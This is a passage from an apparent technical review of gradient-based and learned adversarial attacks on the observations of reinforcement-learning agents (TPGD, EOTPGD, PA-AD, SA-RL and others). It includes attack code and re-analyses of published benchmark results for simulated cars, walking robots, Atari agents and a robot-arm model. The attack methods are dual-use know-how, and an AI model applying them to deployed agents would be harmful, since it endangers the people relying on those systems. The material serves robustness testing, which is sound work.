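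It is easy to introduce this bias by accident. The EOTPGD function in Torchattacks accepts one set of labels for the whole attack, so passing in a sampled action causes the bias. In the formula that Duan and colleagues give for PGD, the altered action has a step number but the clean action doesn't, so the formula doesn't show whether they draw the clean action once or at every step. Using the mean clean action as the label removes the bias and half of the noise variance. Using the mean for both actions removes all the noise, and for a fixed variance the attack then takes the same steps as TPGD.

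#### When the variance depends on the observation

Some policies also calculate σ from the observation, so an attack can change how random the agent is as well as its average action. The losses then favour different changes. This table compares three changes to a single action with a clean σ of 1.

| Change | KL divergence | Bhattacharyya distance | Change in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
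| Mean moves by 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | +1 |
| σ halves | 0.81 | 0.112 | −0.75 |
| σ doubles | 0.32 | 0.112 | +3 |

If an attack could only shift the mean of the agent's actions or raise or lower their standard deviation σ, each loss would lead to a different choice. TPGD would lower σ, making the agent more predictable, while EOTPGD with squared error would raise it, making the agent more random. An attack using the Bhattacharyya distance would shift the mean. Taking more samples no longer brings EOTPGD closer to TPGD, because their average gradients can change σ in opposite directions.

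Making an agent more predictable may do little harm. Evaluators often turn off the randomness and use the mean action. TPGD can therefore use its perturbation budget on a change that doesn't affect the test, so a tester should also try a version that compares only the means. One attack in *ARB4WM* (2026) instead increases the spread of actions to make the agent indecisive. That attack has no gradient if the variance is fixed.

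### Implementation traps

The TPGD code in Torchattacks applies a softmax to the model's output. Kim says that models must return one vector of class scores, but a vector of continuous actions has the same shape, so the code can accept it without an error. Adding the same amount to every output does not change the softmax. If an attack lowers a car's speed and steering commands by 0.6 each, from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, −0.4), the library's loss is zero, although the Gaussian KL divergence at σ = 0.5 is 1.44. If the agent outputs only one action value, the softmax is always 1, so the gradient is always zero and the attack adds little more than its starting noise.

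The function below uses the policy's actual distribution instead. It assumes that `policy(obs)` returns a PyTorch distribution, which can be Gaussian or categorical.

```python
import torch
from torch.distributions import kl_divergence

def tpgd_policy(policy, obs, eps, alpha, steps):
    with torch.no_grad():
        clean = policy(obs)
    x = obs + 0.001 * torch.randn_like(obs)
    for _ in range(steps):
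        x = x.detach().requires_grad_(True)
        loss = kl_divergence(clean, policy(x)).sum()
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
        x = x.detach() + alpha * grad.sign()
        x = obs + (x - obs).clamp(-eps, eps)
    return x.detach()
```

The function leaves out the library's final clip to the range 0 to 1, which suits pixels but not most sensor readings. That clip would change a normalised reading of −1.3 to 0, a shift 13 times larger than a budget of 0.1, and the attack would look far stronger than it is. Testers should clip only to the sensor's actual limits.

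The attack budget ε needs a common scale across state variables. If a joint angle normally varies by 0.2 radians and a speed by 5 metres per second, an unscaled ε of 0.1 allows a change of half the normal variation in the angle but only a fiftieth in the speed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their robot tasks by applying the budget to normalised states. If the agent normalises its inputs with running averages, the tester should freeze those averages before the attack begins.

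The same numerical budget allows different amounts of change under different norms. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library of attacks on agents, uses the L∞ norm for agents with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm for those with continuous actions. Humanoid has 376 state values, so an L∞ budget of 0.075 allows a Euclidean change of up to √376 × 0.075 ≈ 1.45. Entering 0.075 as a Euclidean budget would make the largest allowed Euclidean change about 19 times smaller.

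Image transformations rarely make sense for sensor vectors. The input-diversity attack resizes and shifts its input, which in a sensor vector can blend a speed with an acceleration or put a lidar distance where a compass reading belongs. The average gradient then comes from inputs that the agent would never receive. Simulated sensor noise or small calibration errors are better choices if the attack has to work under real variation.

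EOTPGD also needs randomness, and there is none if the evaluation uses the mean action of a deterministic network. If the policy samples its actions, gradients must pass through the sampling step. In PyTorch, a Gaussian's `rsample()` allows this but `sample()` doesn't.

The noisy start is easy to leave out when adapting the code. *CIVA* describes a version of MAD that begins with no perturbation, where the KL gradient should be zero. The attack still altered the images in the paper's tests, so rounding errors or randomness inside the agent may have determined the direction of the first step. The attack lowered the reward on a walking task by only 1.84%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how the search started.

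Small steps can leave part of the perturbation budget unused. *RoAd-RL* defaults to ten steps of ε/10, so a value that starts at the centre reaches the edge only if all ten signs agree. If a random start puts the value at the wrong edge, ten steps can only bring it back to the centre.

Some published formulas have the wrong sign. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues subtract the gradient of a quantity they want to maximise, and Wang's pseudocode leaves out the minus sign in the loss. Anyone who copies either one will push the agent towards its clean behaviour. Plotting the intended loss at each step reveals the mistake.

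If the agent has memory, the tester should save it before the attack, restore it before every trial run, and update it only when the agent takes its real action. Otherwise, each trial run during the attack would update the memory, and ten attack steps would make the agent behave as if it had seen ten extra observations.

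## TPGD and EOTPGD compared on agents before and after defensive training

In three studies published in 2025, a group led from the University of Hong Kong ran PGD, TPGD and EOTPGD on the same reinforcement-learning agents. Each study introduced a new attack and used the older ones as baselines, so none was designed to compare TPGD with EOTPGD. TPGD did better than EOTPGD on simulated cars and slightly worse on walking robots, but most of the differences are small enough to be noise.

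### Simulated cars

Duan and colleagues used three driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation problems. The car must reach a target (Goal), keep to a circular path (Circle) or activate buttons (Button), while avoiding hazards and boundaries. The agent reads lidar and motion sensors and controls the car's speed and steering. The team trained the agents with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

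The iterative attacks ran for 50 or 100 steps with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 2/255. PGD raised the squared difference between sampled actions. DAPGD, the team's own attack, works like TPGD but uses the Bhattacharyya distance instead of KL divergence. To make defended agents, the team trained each agent under 50-step PGD for another 5 million steps, half as long as the original training.

The table gives the average reward per episode before and after this defensive training, from 1,000 episodes in three experiments. Lower rewards mean a stronger attack.

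| Attack (steps) | Goal, before | Goal, after | Circle, before | Circle, after | Button, before | Button, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | – | 42.1 | – | 9.1 | – |
| Fast gradient sign (1) | 23.1 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| PGD (50) | 24.6 | 24.7 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| PGD (100) | 23.0 | 22.4 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| TPGD (50) | 20.3 | 22.5 | 33.9 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
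| TPGD (100) | 20.7 | 22.7 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| EOTPGD (50) | 21.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| EOTPGD (100) | 21.0 | 22.9 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| DAPGD (50) | 20.1 | 22.7 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| DAPGD (100) | 20.0 | 21.2 | 33.5 | 37.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

#### Which differences are larger than the noise

Duan and colleagues print a ± value next to each average but don't define it. Some are as small as 0.007 on a reward of about 40, which makes sense only as a spread between averages over many episodes. The ± values are probably standard deviations across the three experiments. If so, the standard error of the difference between two attacks' averages, with ± values a and b, is √((a² + b²)/3).

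This table applies the formula to TPGD's lead, which is the reward under EOTPGD minus the reward under TPGD.

| | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 50 steps | 0.70 ± 0.95 | 6.40 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.60 |
| Before training, 100 steps | 0.33 ± 0.77 | 6.49 ± 0.06 | −0.18 ± 0.34 |
| After training, 50 steps | 0.53 ± 0.52 | 1.21 ± 0.03 | −0.60 ± 0.22 |
| After training, 100 steps | 0.21 ± 0.26 | 1.38 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.50 |

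Only the lead on Circle clearly exceeds the noise. The next-largest difference relative to its error is EOTPGD's lead on the defended Button agent at 50 steps, but TPGD is ahead again at 100 steps. Each average comes from only three experiments, so one gap of that size among twelve comparisons is not surprising.

These errors probably don't cover the variation between separately trained agents, which can be large. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a defence trained with three random seeds averaged about 95% success under attack for each seed, but success under the worst attack condition was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. The Circle result is reliable for the agent Duan and colleagues tested, but a retrained agent might give a different gap.

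#### Why plain PGD did so badly

On all three undefended agents, the fast gradient sign method lowered the reward more in a single step than PGD did in 50. For white-box attacks, this is a standard sign that the longer search is not working properly.

The likely cause is noise from the randomly sampled actions in PGD's loss, which matters most early in the attack. If the gradient signs were entirely random, each sensor value would typically be √50 × 2/255 ≈ 0.055 from its starting point after 50 steps. That is little more than half the budget, whereas the single-step attack uses all of it. After 100 steps the distance would be about 0.078, which fits with PGD becoming stronger on every undefended agent when the number of steps doubled. TPGD, whose loss contains no sampled actions, gained almost nothing from the extra steps.

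EOTPGD averages out some of the sampling noise, and it nearly matched TPGD on Goal and Button. On Circle it lowered the undefended agent's reward by only 1.9, compared with 8.3 for TPGD, and doubling the steps made no difference. Duan and colleagues don't state how many gradients they averaged. If they used the Torchattacks default of two, much of the noise remained. If they also kept the same sampled clean action throughout an attack, more averaging would not have corrected the resulting bias. Repeating the Circle test with 2, 10 and 50 samples, and a fresh clean action each time, would distinguish between these explanations.

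#### What the defensive training changed

After defensive training, all three agents kept more reward under TPGD, and TPGD's lead over EOTPGD on Circle shrank from 6.4 to 1.2. The team doesn't report the defended agents' reward without an attack, so readers can't calculate how much reward each attack removed.

After defensive training, the Circle agent's reward under 50-step PGD, the attack it had trained against, fell from 41.4 to 39.9, most plausibly because the training also lowered its ordinary reward. The mildest attack on the defended agent, an input-diversity attack, left a reward of 40.4. Assuming no attack raises the agent's reward, its unattacked reward was at least 40.4, and TPGD removed at least 2.3. If its unattacked reward was still 42.1, its level before training, TPGD removed 4.0. Both figures are well below the 8.3 that TPGD removed before training, so the agent probably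 became more robust.

Some of the improvement on Goal and Button could have come from the longer training itself. A fair control would be an agent trained for the same additional 5 million steps without an attack.

PGD also makes these agents look more robust than they are, because they trained against it. The defended Button agent kept a higher reward under 50-step PGD than under any other attack. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares two defences with the same perturbation budget. One trains against a new PGD attack at every step, and the other trains against perturbations that the developers generate in advance and hold constant for a whole episode. The agents' robustness depended on which kind of perturbation they had seen in training, so a good result against one kind is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

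#### The headline percentages

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced rewards by 18.67% more than the best baseline before defensive training and by 25.38% more afterwards. Readers can reconstruct both figures from the published rewards by comparing, for each task, the largest reduction under DAPGD with the largest under any other attack, whichever number of steps produced it.

Before training, DAPGD's reduction was larger by 6.5% on Goal, 4.8% on Circle and 44.7% on Button. The 18.67% is the average of these three figures, so it depends mostly on Button, where the noise is large compared with the reward.

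For agents after defensive training, the calculation matches the published 25.38% if the reductions are measured from the reward under 50-step PGD, as if that were the unattacked reward. Measuring them from the undefended agents' unattacked rewards, which is also the wrong baseline, gives 19.4%.

### Can the Bhattacharyya distance be better than KL?

DAPGD and TPGD use the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the loss should be the main difference between them. Duan and colleagues credit the Bhattacharyya distance for DAPGD's better results. They ran DAPGD on Button with three other distances: KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and 2-Wasserstein distance (based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). The Bhattacharyya distance gave the lowest reward at every number of steps.

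If the policy is Gaussian with a fixed variance, this advantage can't come from the distance itself. The previous section showed that KL and the Bhattacharyya distance then differ only by a constant factor. If speed and steering have the same fixed variance σ² and the attack moves the mean action by Δμ, the 2-Wasserstein distance is ‖Δμ‖. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no simple formula, but it rises whenever ‖Δμ‖/σ rises. All four attacks would therefore produce the same observations from the same starting noise, apart from rounding. If speed and steering have different fixed variances, only the 2-Wasserstein attack differs from the other three, because that distance doesn't divide by the variance.

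DAPGD's lead over TPGD is also inconsistent. Before defensive training, its lead on Circle was 0.52 ± 0.05 at 50 steps and 0.29 ± 0.07 at 100 steps. After training, the lead was only about 0.1. On the defended Goal agent, DAPGD was 0.25 behind at 50 steps and 1.56 ahead at 100. It is hard to see why a better loss would produce this pattern.

There are several other possible explanations:

- The policy's variance may depend on the observation, in which case the losses really do favour different changes. TRPO implementations commonly learn a single standard deviation for each action, regardless of the observation, but Duan and colleagues don't say which kind they used.
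- The team may have used the Torchattacks version of TPGD, whose softmax misses any change that shifts the speed and steering commands equally.
- The ± values may be too small because they don't capture every source of variation between runs.

The published pseudocode for DAPGD mistakenly adds the clipped change to the altered observation instead of the original one. If the experiments followed it literally, a sensor value whose gradient kept its sign would end up about 5.2 away from its true value after 50 steps, roughly 50 times the budget. This is probably only a printing mistake, because such a large change should have done far more damage than TPGD, and the two attacks gave similar rewards.

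A tester can check in a few minutes whether the choice of distance matters for a particular agent. The tester runs both losses on the same observation, with the same starting noise, and compares the altered observations. If they match, the choice makes no difference for that observation.

### Walking robots

In the second study, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each robot runs forward for up to four seconds and stops early if it falls. Its policy reads 34 values, including body height, joint angles and speeds, and controls 12 joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with torque. The team trained the robots with PPO. Their new attack, STAR, learns which sensor values to change most.

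The budget was 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal, and the iterative attacks ran for 20 iterations. The table gives the average reward per step over 20 episodes. The ± values are standard errors, calculated by dividing the published standard deviations by √20.

| Attack | Aliengo reward | Aliengo drop | ANYmal reward | ANYmal drop, as printed | ANYmal drop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
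| None | 0.941 ± 0.002 | – | 1.141 ± 0.000 | – | – |
| PGD | 0.701 ± 0.017 | 25.5% | 0.804 ± 0.008 | 35.8% | 29.5% |
| TPGD | 0.734 ± 0.010 | 22.0% | 0.826 ± 0.009 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| EOTPGD | 0.685 ± 0.018 | 27.2% | 0.791 ± 0.009 | 37.2% | 30.7% |
| STAR | 0.622 ± 0.018 | 33.9% | 0.714 ± 0.014 | 45.4% | 37.4% |

The printed percentages for ANYmal are wrong because they divide by Aliengo's unattacked reward. STAR lowered ANYmal's reward by 0.427. Dividing by Aliengo's 0.941 gives the printed 45.4%, while dividing by ANYmal's own 1.141 gives 37.4%. Forward speed has the same mistake, and STAR's printed drop of 24.4% should be 23.2%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the attacks, but STAR no longer looks much more damaging to ANYmal than to Aliengo, because most of the printed difference disappears.

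On both robots, EOTPGD was the strongest of the three PGD attacks and TPGD the weakest, whereas TPGD clearly won on Circle. EOTPGD led TPGD by 0.049 ± 0.021 on Aliengo and 0.035 ± 0.013 on ANYmal. Each lead is about two and a half standard errors, which is moderate evidence of a real difference on these two robots. EOTPGD led plain PGD by only 0.016 ± 0.025 on Aliengo and 0.013 ± 0.012 on ANYmal, which could easily be chance. At ten steps on Aliengo, TPGD came between the other two, but no gap was clearly larger than the noise.

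#### ANYmal on three terrains

The third study, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), tested ANYmal on flat ground, hills and a field of obstacles. The budget was 0.125. Each average is over ten episodes, and the ± values are again standard errors.

| Terrain | No attack | PGD | TPGD | EOTPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
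| Flat | 0.975 | 0.831 ± 0.052 | 0.801 ± 0.068 | 0.779 ± 0.087 |
| Hills | 0.920 | 0.827 ± 0.028 | 0.858 ± 0.014 | 0.817 ± 0.038 |
| Obstacles | 0.881 | 0.744 ± 0.056 | 0.590 ± 0.148 | 0.588 ± 0.145 |

EOTPGD had the lowest average on every terrain, but never by more than about one standard error compared with TPGD. The standard errors are large because a few falls can change the average substantially. On flat ground, the robot fell in four of ten episodes under EOTPGD and two of ten under TPGD. With so few falls, ranking the attacks would require many more episodes.

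#### The robots after defensive training

In the STAR study, Zhang and colleagues trained both robots further while STAR attacked them. In their box plots of 20 episodes per attack, Aliengo's median reward was above 0.83 under every attack, compared with 0.65 to 0.8 before training. ANYmal's median was above 1.0 under every attack, whereas before training it was below 0.95 under every attack except the single-step one.

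If training didn't change the rewards the robots earned when not under attack, no attack lowered the median reward by more than about 12% on either robot. The team describes the results for all the attacks together, so these figures don't show whether TPGD or EOTPGD was stronger after training, but they do limit how much the choice between the two can matter on these defended robots.

The training budgets are uncertain too. The study gives 0.025 for ANYmal and 0.1 for Aliengo, the reverse of the budgets in its attack tests. This is probably a mistake. If it isn't, Aliengo trained against perturbations four times as large as in the attack tests, and ANYmal against perturbations a quarter of the size.

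The terrain study also trained ANYmal against its own learned attack, but for much less time. Before this training, TPGD and EOTPGD each lowered the reward by almost 0.3 on the obstacle field. Afterwards, every attack lowered it by less than 0.1 on the obstacle field and by less than 0.05 on flat ground.

### Why the order changed

The two attacks gave nearly equal results on both robots, probably because the robots' actions, unlike the cars', weren't random. ANYmal's unattacked reward, speed and fall rate all had a standard deviation of 0.000 over 20 episodes. That would be very unlikely if the robot had sampled its actions with any real spread, so the team probably used the policy's mean actions. If the attack's loss used them too, EOTPGD had no randomness to average over and was just PGD with more computation. TPGD would also have lost its main advantage, which is avoiding the noise from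 sampled actions.

This explains why PGD and EOTPGD caught up, but not why TPGD fell behind. If PGD and EOTPGD were in fact the same attack, their results can be pooled, and TPGD is about 2.6 standard errors weaker than the pooled result on each robot. TPGD may be weaker because its KL loss, unlike squared error, gives more weight to the joints where the policy is most certain of its action. Errors in those joints are not necessarily the ones that make a robot slow down or fall.

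The step size may also have played a part. In the robot tests it was ε/N for an attack of N steps, so part of the budget goes unused whenever the gradient's sign changes between steps. If 18 of 20 steps go in one direction and two go in the other, a value that starts at the centre gets only 80% of the way to the edge. In the car tests, 50 steps of 2/255 add up to almost four times the budget, so early mistakes matter little. The ε/N rule weakens every attack, but it would weaken TPGD more if TPGD's signs changed more often in the early steps, when its gradient depends heavily on the starting noise.

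Under this rule, the steps get smaller as their number grows, so the total distance stays the same and going from 10 to 20 steps doesn't show whether the attacks have converged. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* instead uses steps of 2ε/N, which allow a value to reach the edge even if a quarter of its steps have the wrong sign. It also repeats its main PGD test from five random starting points and keeps the lowest success rate.

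The studies also differ in the training algorithm, the budget and the task, and each result may reflect the particular agent tested. A direct test would attack the same agents first when they sample their actions and then when they take the mean action, using the same step size and number of gradients. If the explanation above is right, TPGD should have a clear lead only when the actions are sampled.

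### Averaging on a vision-language-action model

The robot arm study by Trinh and colleagues, from July 2026, averaged two gradients per step over slightly altered camera images. The results for the four groups of tasks show how uncertain the average gain of 1.7 percentage points over plain PGD is:

| Task group | Success under PGD | Success under averaged PGD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
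| Object | 40.0% ± 14.2 | 40.7% ± 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Spatial | 10.0% ± 1.2 | 8.0% ± 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Goal | 11.3% ± 2.9 | 10.0% ± 3.1 | −1.3 |
| Long tasks | 11.3% ± 1.3 | 7.3% ± 0.7 | −4.0 |

Each figure comes from three random seeds with 50 episodes each. Trinh and colleagues label their ± values as standard errors, but they must be standard deviations, so the ± values here are the published ones divided by √3. One published entry for the single-step attack is 56.7% ± 49.1. If 49.1 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 85, but three percentages can't have a standard deviation above 58.

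Assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the average change with these errors is −1.7 ± 3.8 points. Without the Object group, where plain PGD varied so much between seeds, it is −2.4 ± 1.7. The test therefore can't distinguish a small gain from none. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that two samples is fewer than the usual 8 to 16.

They also ran Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, as a second check for gradient masking. It left the success rate at 95.5%, barely below the 96.5% without an attack. But they gave it only 100 queries per attack, compared with up to 5,000 in AutoAttack, so its failure is weak evidence against gradient masking. Averaged PGD provided stronger evidence by reducing success to zero in all four groups when the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255. The search was therefore not stuck at the larger budget, though it may still have missed the worst case at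 8/255.

### What other recent studies use

Other work on defended agents often uses neither TPGD nor EOTPGD by name. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tests agents on four simulated movement tasks against random noise, the maximal-action-difference attack (MAD), Robust Sarsa, a version of PGD that lowers the agent's own estimate of future reward, and attackers that learn by reinforcement learning. MAD is the closest substitute for TPGD because it usually maximises the same KL divergence, but none of these attacks is a substitute for EOTPGD. To judge how a newer defence would fare against TPGD, a reader can start with its MAD results, after checking which loss and starting noise the attack used.

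## What attacks on single observations miss in defended agents

PGD, TPGD and EOTPGD compute a perturbation for one observation at a time. They optimize it to change the agent's output at that step, without accounting for its effect on later steps. An agent can therefore perform well under all three attacks and still do badly against an attacker that plans ahead.

### When a larger change in action does less harm

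Suppose a delivery robot makes two decisions. At a junction it chooses between two wide corridors and a narrow bridge, and then it drives to the end of its route. Every route earns a reward of 10 without an attack. Steering errors do no harm in the corridors, but on the bridge a small perturbation is enough to send the robot over the edge, for a reward of −10.

The attacker's budget allows either of two changes at the junction. The last column assumes that the attacker also perturbs the second decision.

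| Change at the junction | First corridor | Second corridor | Bridge | KL divergence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 8 |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 8 |
| Smaller | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 2 |

The larger change only moves the robot from one corridor to the other, which does it no harm. TPGD would pick this change for its higher KL divergence. PGD and EOTPGD would pick it too, because it takes the most probability away from the first corridor, the robot's preferred choice. The smaller change sends the robot onto the bridge four times as often. An attack that steers the robot towards low-value routes could also miss the smaller change, since all three routes are worth 10 when nobody interferes later.

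The strongest attack may push an agent towards the action it already prefers. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove this in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* with a two-step problem in which the best first action leads to the state where the attacker can do the most damage.

An agent may also recover from a wrong action. In the STAR study, Zhang and colleagues perturbed all the sensor values of a four-wheeled robot equally. The robot strayed a little but still reached its goal. When they concentrated the same perturbation budget on its forward-facing sensors, the robot ran into hazards and never reached its goal.

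Making the agent's network less sensitive doesn't remove all of these weaknesses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that looks up its actions in a table and has no neural network. An attacker who shifts the agent's apparent position by one cell can still repeatedly drive it into a trap. The agent is vulnerable because its planned route passes too close to the traps to be safe when its observed position may be wrong.

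### Attacks that learn from whole episodes

The same paper describes how to search for the worst attack over an entire episode. The agent's weights stay fixed, and the attacker treats the agent and its surroundings as one environment:

1. The attacker's own policy receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the method projects back into the budget.
2. The agent acts on the altered observation and earns a reward r.
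3. The attacker receives −r and improves its policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO.

Solving this exactly gives the worst possible attack in a small problem with a finite number of states, but using a neural network as the attacker gives only an approximation. The method, which later papers call SA-RL, needs no gradients from the agent. On two simulated robots, the earlier Robust Sarsa attack left a small positive reward, while SA-RL made the robots run backwards and earn a large negative reward.

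SA-RL has to learn an output for every observation value, which is hard when the observation is an image. PA-AD, proposed by Sun and colleagues, splits the task between a learned "director", which chooses which way to push the agent's action distribution, and an "actor", which uses ordinary gradient steps to search for a perturbation that pushes it that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions but thousands of pixels, so the director has far less to learn than SA-RL. On the game RoadRunner, an undefended agent's score fell from 46,278 to 43,615 under SA-RL and to 0 under PA-AD, with equal training for both attackers. Each pixel could change by at most 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level, so a system that rounds pixels to whole levels would erase these perturbations.

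STAR learns a soft mask to reduce changes to sensor values that have little influence on the outcome. Its objective also raises the mutual information between perturbations, states and the agent's actions, to make the agent visit more states and lead it into ones where it is vulnerable. Changing one sensor less allows larger changes to the others under a Euclidean budget, but not under an L∞ budget, where each sensor has its own limit. There, a mask can help only by leaving out changes that work against the attack.

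### PA-AD against agents trained to be robust

Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of defended agent. SA-PPO penalises changes in the policy. ATLA-PPO alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with a PA-AD attacker. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes on two simulated walking tasks.

| Agent | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
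|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker, ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker, PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

MAD, which shares TPGD's objective, barely affected five of these six agents, but PA-AD reduced every agent's reward by at least 45%. Training against PA-AD helped, but it also makes PA-AD a less demanding test of the agents trained that way. On a third task, Hopper, the PA-ATLA-PPO agent, which was trained against PA-AD, earned a reward of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

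The gap was wider still for RADIAL-DQN, an Atari agent that Oikarinen and colleagues trained using calculated bounds on how far its outputs could move. These are its scores on RoadRunner at ε = 3/255, beside those of RADIAL-A3C, which had the same kind of defence but a different learning algorithm:

| Attack | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-A3C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,102 | 30,854 |
| Random noise | 23,766 | 30,690 |
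| PGD away from the preferred action | 9,808 | 30,198 |
| The same with momentum | 35,598 | 29,936 |
| PGD towards the lowest-value action | 39,866 | 29,988 |
| MAD | 18,994 | 31,170 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 | 29,768 |

The paper's text says that RADIAL-DQN can score above 10,000 under other attacks, but that figure comes from earlier tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. In this comparison, plain PGD lowered its score to slightly below 10,000. Every gradient attack here used 30 PGD steps of the same size, so PA-AD's advantage came mainly from choosing better targets. The attack budget also mattered, since RADIAL-DQN still scored 38,214 under PA-AD at a budget of 1/255. RADIAL-A3C's score barely fell under any attack, so a defended agent can pass this test.

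### Agents and attacks with memory

Some agents carry information from frame to frame. DreamerV3, a world-model agent, learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal state that it updates with each new image. This state can smooth out a perturbation that changes randomly between frames.

*CIVA* deals with this by reusing the same directions throughout an episode. The attack first runs PGD on 600 recorded frames to lower the agent's estimate of future reward. It then extracts the 32 directions that best summarise the resulting perturbations, each of which has 12,288 pixel values. During the episode, it searches only among combinations of these directions and blends each new perturbation with the previous one.

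At ε = 24/255, the attack lowered DreamerV3's reward on a walking task from 952 to 704, or 26%. PA-AD changed the agent's action distribution more, with a KL divergence of 1.35 compared with 1.13, but lowered the reward by only 17%. On the game Pong, CIVA cut the score from 21 to 3, MAD to 7, and PA-AD to 17, so an attack that works best on one kind of agent may do poorly on another. Each result is an average of only five episodes, and the agents had no defensive training.

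The attack's strength came mostly from choosing the right directions. The drop on the walking task was 7% with 32 random directions and 13% with PGD over all pixels. Removing the blending between frames made the attack slightly stronger, with a 27% drop, so blending mainly makes the perturbation harder to notice.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AAT, a transformer that attacks using a history of steps instead of a single observation. It reads past states, actions and perturbations over short, medium and long windows and outputs the next perturbation in one pass. It learns from recorded attacks, favouring perturbations that reduced later reward more than usual.

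The Pong tests of AAT covered four learning algorithms with three defences each. An adversarially trained DQN agent scored 17.88 without an attack, 16.08 under the single-step gradient attack, −4.67 under PA-AD and −10.21 under AAT. AAT was the strongest attack in eight of the twelve cases. The comparison left out multi-step PGD and TPGD, so it doesn't show how much of the damage a better-tuned gradient attack could have done.

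AAT also needs good examples to learn from. On the game Seaquest, an undefended DQN agent scored 2,385 without an attack. AAT reduced this to 360 after learning from episodes in which a gradient attack had removed more than 80% of the reward, but only to 2,326 after learning from random perturbations. A tester whose gradient attacks all fail may therefore have no useful episodes for AAT to learn from.

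### What learned attacks cost

TPGD can attack a trained agent immediately, but a learned attacker must be trained first. Sun and colleagues trained each PA-AD attacker for 2 million steps on the smaller walking tasks, which took about 1.4 hours on one graphics card, and for 5 million steps on Ant, which took 3.8 hours. The attacker also needs access to the reward, or something close to it, during training. Both requirements are easy to meet in a simulator, but it is rarely practical to run a physical robot for millions of steps while an attacker learns to make it fall.

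The result from a single attacker is also unreliable evidence. Sun and colleagues trained attackers with 216 different settings against an undefended Walker agent. Only one SA-RL setting brought the reward below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. A tester picking settings at random would need to try 195 for a 90% chance of finding the one that worked. About a fifth of the PA-AD settings brought the reward below 2,000, so trying around ten would give about the same chance of finding one that worked.

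The algorithm that trains the attacker can matter just as much. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* compares PA-AD attackers trained with PPO and with SAC, another common algorithm. All four agents in this table were trained for robustness, and VALT is the paper's own method. The value-estimate column gives results for a PGD attack that lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward.

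| Agent | No attack | MAD | PGD on the value estimate | PA-AD, trained with SAC | PA-AD, trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, Robust-PPO | 4,323 | 4,305 | 4,162 | 281 | 3,967 |
| Hopper, Robust-PPO | 3,617 | 3,236 | 3,559 | 3,278 | 2,188 |
| Ant, WocaR-PPO | 5,501 | 4,496 | 5,296 | −637 | 896 |
| Ant, VALT-SOFT | 6,719 | 5,287 | 2,757 | 5,152 | 3,684 |

On Walker2d, a tester who used only the PPO attacker would have called the agent robust. Based on the published standard deviations, 898 and 889 over 20 episodes, the agent probably failed early in about 19 episodes under the SAC attacker and in about one under the PPO attacker. On Hopper, the PPO attacker was stronger.

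The last row shows why learned attacks can't replace attacks that take less compute. PGD on the value estimate did more damage to that agent than any learned attacker did. The same was true of four of the eight VALT agents, although the margin on Hopper was small.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the best attacker settings for one defence didn't carry over to others, so reusing them can make a new defence look stronger than it is. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. At 1.4 hours per attacker, this would take 136 days on one card. *WMAttack* (2026) treats choosing the settings as a search with a limited budget, using results from earlier attacks and other tasks to decide which to try next.

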